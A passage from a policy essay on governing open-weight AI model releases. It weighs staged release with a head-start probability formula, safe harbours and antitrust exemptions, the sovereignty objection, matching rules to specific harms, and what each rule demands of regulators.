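Giving defenders a head start helps only if they finish protecting themselves before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. Under Commey's assumptions, the chance of this is

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the head start in years.

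With Commey's λ of 0.95, an organisation that needs three months on average to protect itself (μ = 4) has a 14% chance of finishing in time if it gets a two-week head start, like the one before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. With six months, the chance is 74%. A water plant that needs a year on average would have only a 32% chance with six months. These numbers are illustrative too, but they suggest that a short stage is useful mainly for catching problems in the model.

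Staged release also disadvantages some defenders, because smaller projects that no developer thought to invite have to wait until the last stage, and by then sophisticated attackers may have found another model.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from legal liability if it meets certain conditions. Two quite different proposals for open models use the term.

In a discussion of product liability, Public Knowledge (2024), an American advocacy group, raised a safe harbour for open models that undergo certification and testing. Developers, especially small ones, may withhold their weights if they might have to pay for anything strangers do with them. A safe harbour would ease that worry and give developers a reason to let someone test their models. But if the tests were weak, it would remove the threat of lawsuits without making the models safer. A sensible version would lapse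 if the developer hid a result or ignored a fault it knew about before release.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving the leading American developers protection from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to coordinate in ways that harm customers. The developers have asked Congress for such an exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation of their models by Chinese companies. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. Several hosts could then offer the same American model and compete on price, and businesses that now build on Qwen or DeepSeek could plan around the releases.

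This exchange between competition and security would not restore anyone's power to correct published weights. It would help oversight indirectly, by leading more people to use open models that an independent evaluator had tested. Hedlin hopes for the same result in urging the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. The schedule is a weakness because a developer that must publish by a certain date has a reason to want a lenient evaluator. An antitrust exemption would also let the few companies that most need outside oversight coordinate more closely, so Congress would have to limit it to security.

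### The objection from sovereignty

Most of these rules would sometimes keep the strongest models closed. People in Brazil or Germany would then depend on a foreign company and on the government that regulates it. This kind of dependence affected foreign users of Fable 5 in June 2026. In the following days, according to Lawfare, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls".

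A release rule based only on misuse leaves out the benefit of holding a copy that no foreign government can switch off. But access to future weights may still depend on a foreign government. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites or apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that the draft signalled a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open-weight models. If the final rules follow the draft, foreigners could keep the models they have, but China would have more say over which new weights they received.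 They could still rent Chinese services, but a government can cut off that access.

Holding a model's weights also doesn't make a country independent. Another article in Lawfare compares Chinese open-weight models to the cheap telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to Ethiopia. Ethiopia took years to regain its bargaining position. The weights are nearly free, but a country still needs chips, servers, software and engineers to use them. The Centre for Future Generations makes the same point about Europe, which has 5–6% of the world's AI computing capacity. It recommends using public purchasing to support European developers and investing in defences against misuse. It would not force governments to buy open models where closed ones are much better.

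The sovereignty objection is therefore a strong argument against relying only on closed models from one country and against banning open models that have passed their tests, but a weak argument for publishing a model that failed them. Rio's citizens gain little from their city being able to run a hacking tool if every criminal who wants to attack the city can run it too.

### Which rule fits which harm

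Open release with public monitoring works well for faults that harm the people who use the model, such as insecure code, because those users have good reason to install a fix. It might still cause somewhat more harm than a well-run closed service, but the benefits of openness can easily outweigh that difference.

Scams and sexual deepfakes are deliberate, and people can already produce them with small, old models. One more model of the same quality adds little, so the marginal-risk rule would let developers publish it. The rule would not let them publish a model that made abuse much cheaper or more convincing. A threshold based on general ability would never have stopped these small models. Removing abusive images from the training data, pressing platforms to take down models made for abuse, and prosecuting users are likely to achieve more than controls on the largest models.

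Staged release suits models that are capable of hacking, because defenders can use the same capability to find and repair flaws. Closed models should undergo the same tests, since their results show what defenders should prepare for. The length of each stage should depend on how fast the organisations at risk can install repairs.

The case for a lower threshold is strongest for biological weapons. If defences take years, as Amodei expects, a few months of preparation would not help much. One successful attack could also do more damage than thousands of scams, so the average number of misuses is a poor guide. Developers should bear the burden of proof here, and should keep a model closed if fine-tuning makes it dangerous, even if a few sophisticated groups could find a substitute. If a comparable model is already public, withholding another achieves less, and money is better spent on defences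 such as checking orders for synthetic DNA.

### What the rules require of a regulator

Each rule relies on someone competent to apply it and honest enough not to misuse it.

| Rule | What the regulator must do well | If it is incompetent | If it is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with state monitoring | Notice new risks early and organise a response | Harms spread before anyone responds | It demands companies' confidential data for other purposes |
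| Restriction only for marginal risk | Compare a model fairly with the alternatives | It lacks the evidence to restrict anything | It picks the baseline that gives the answer it wants |
| Same review for all | Test many models quickly, including altered versions | Approval misleads users, or a backlog delays everyone | It favours certain companies or countries |
| Lower thresholds for open release | Judge worst-case ability and society's defences | A dangerous model passes, or harmless ones fail | It labels any unwelcome open model dangerous |
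| Staged release | Check the evidence at each stage and choose early recipients | Stages become a formality | It gives friends early access and never reaches the last stage |
| Safe harbour | Certify tests and withdraw protection when a company cheats | Companies get protection for nothing | It protects favoured companies from lawsuits or competition |

Thinking Machines, Concordia AI and Z.ai describe processes that a developer can carry out without a regulator. Relying on these processes avoids political abuse, but it means trusting a company that wants to release its product.

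MacCarthy admits that people may doubt whether the Trump administration can run a review fairly, and says the administration's framework is voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses may face export controls or some other penalty. Z.ai, as a Chinese company, has reason to doubt the fairness of both Washington and its own government. These doubts are a reason to prefer rules that leave officials little discretion, such as a published list of tests or a fixed waiting period, even though such rules will sometimes lead to the wrong decision.

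A regulator can reverse a mistaken delay by approving the release later, but it can't get the weights back after a mistaken approval. This is a good reason to wait when the possible harm is grave. A dishonest regulator could also use it as an excuse to wait forever, so any power to delay publication needs the kind of deadline and court review that Vagle proposes.
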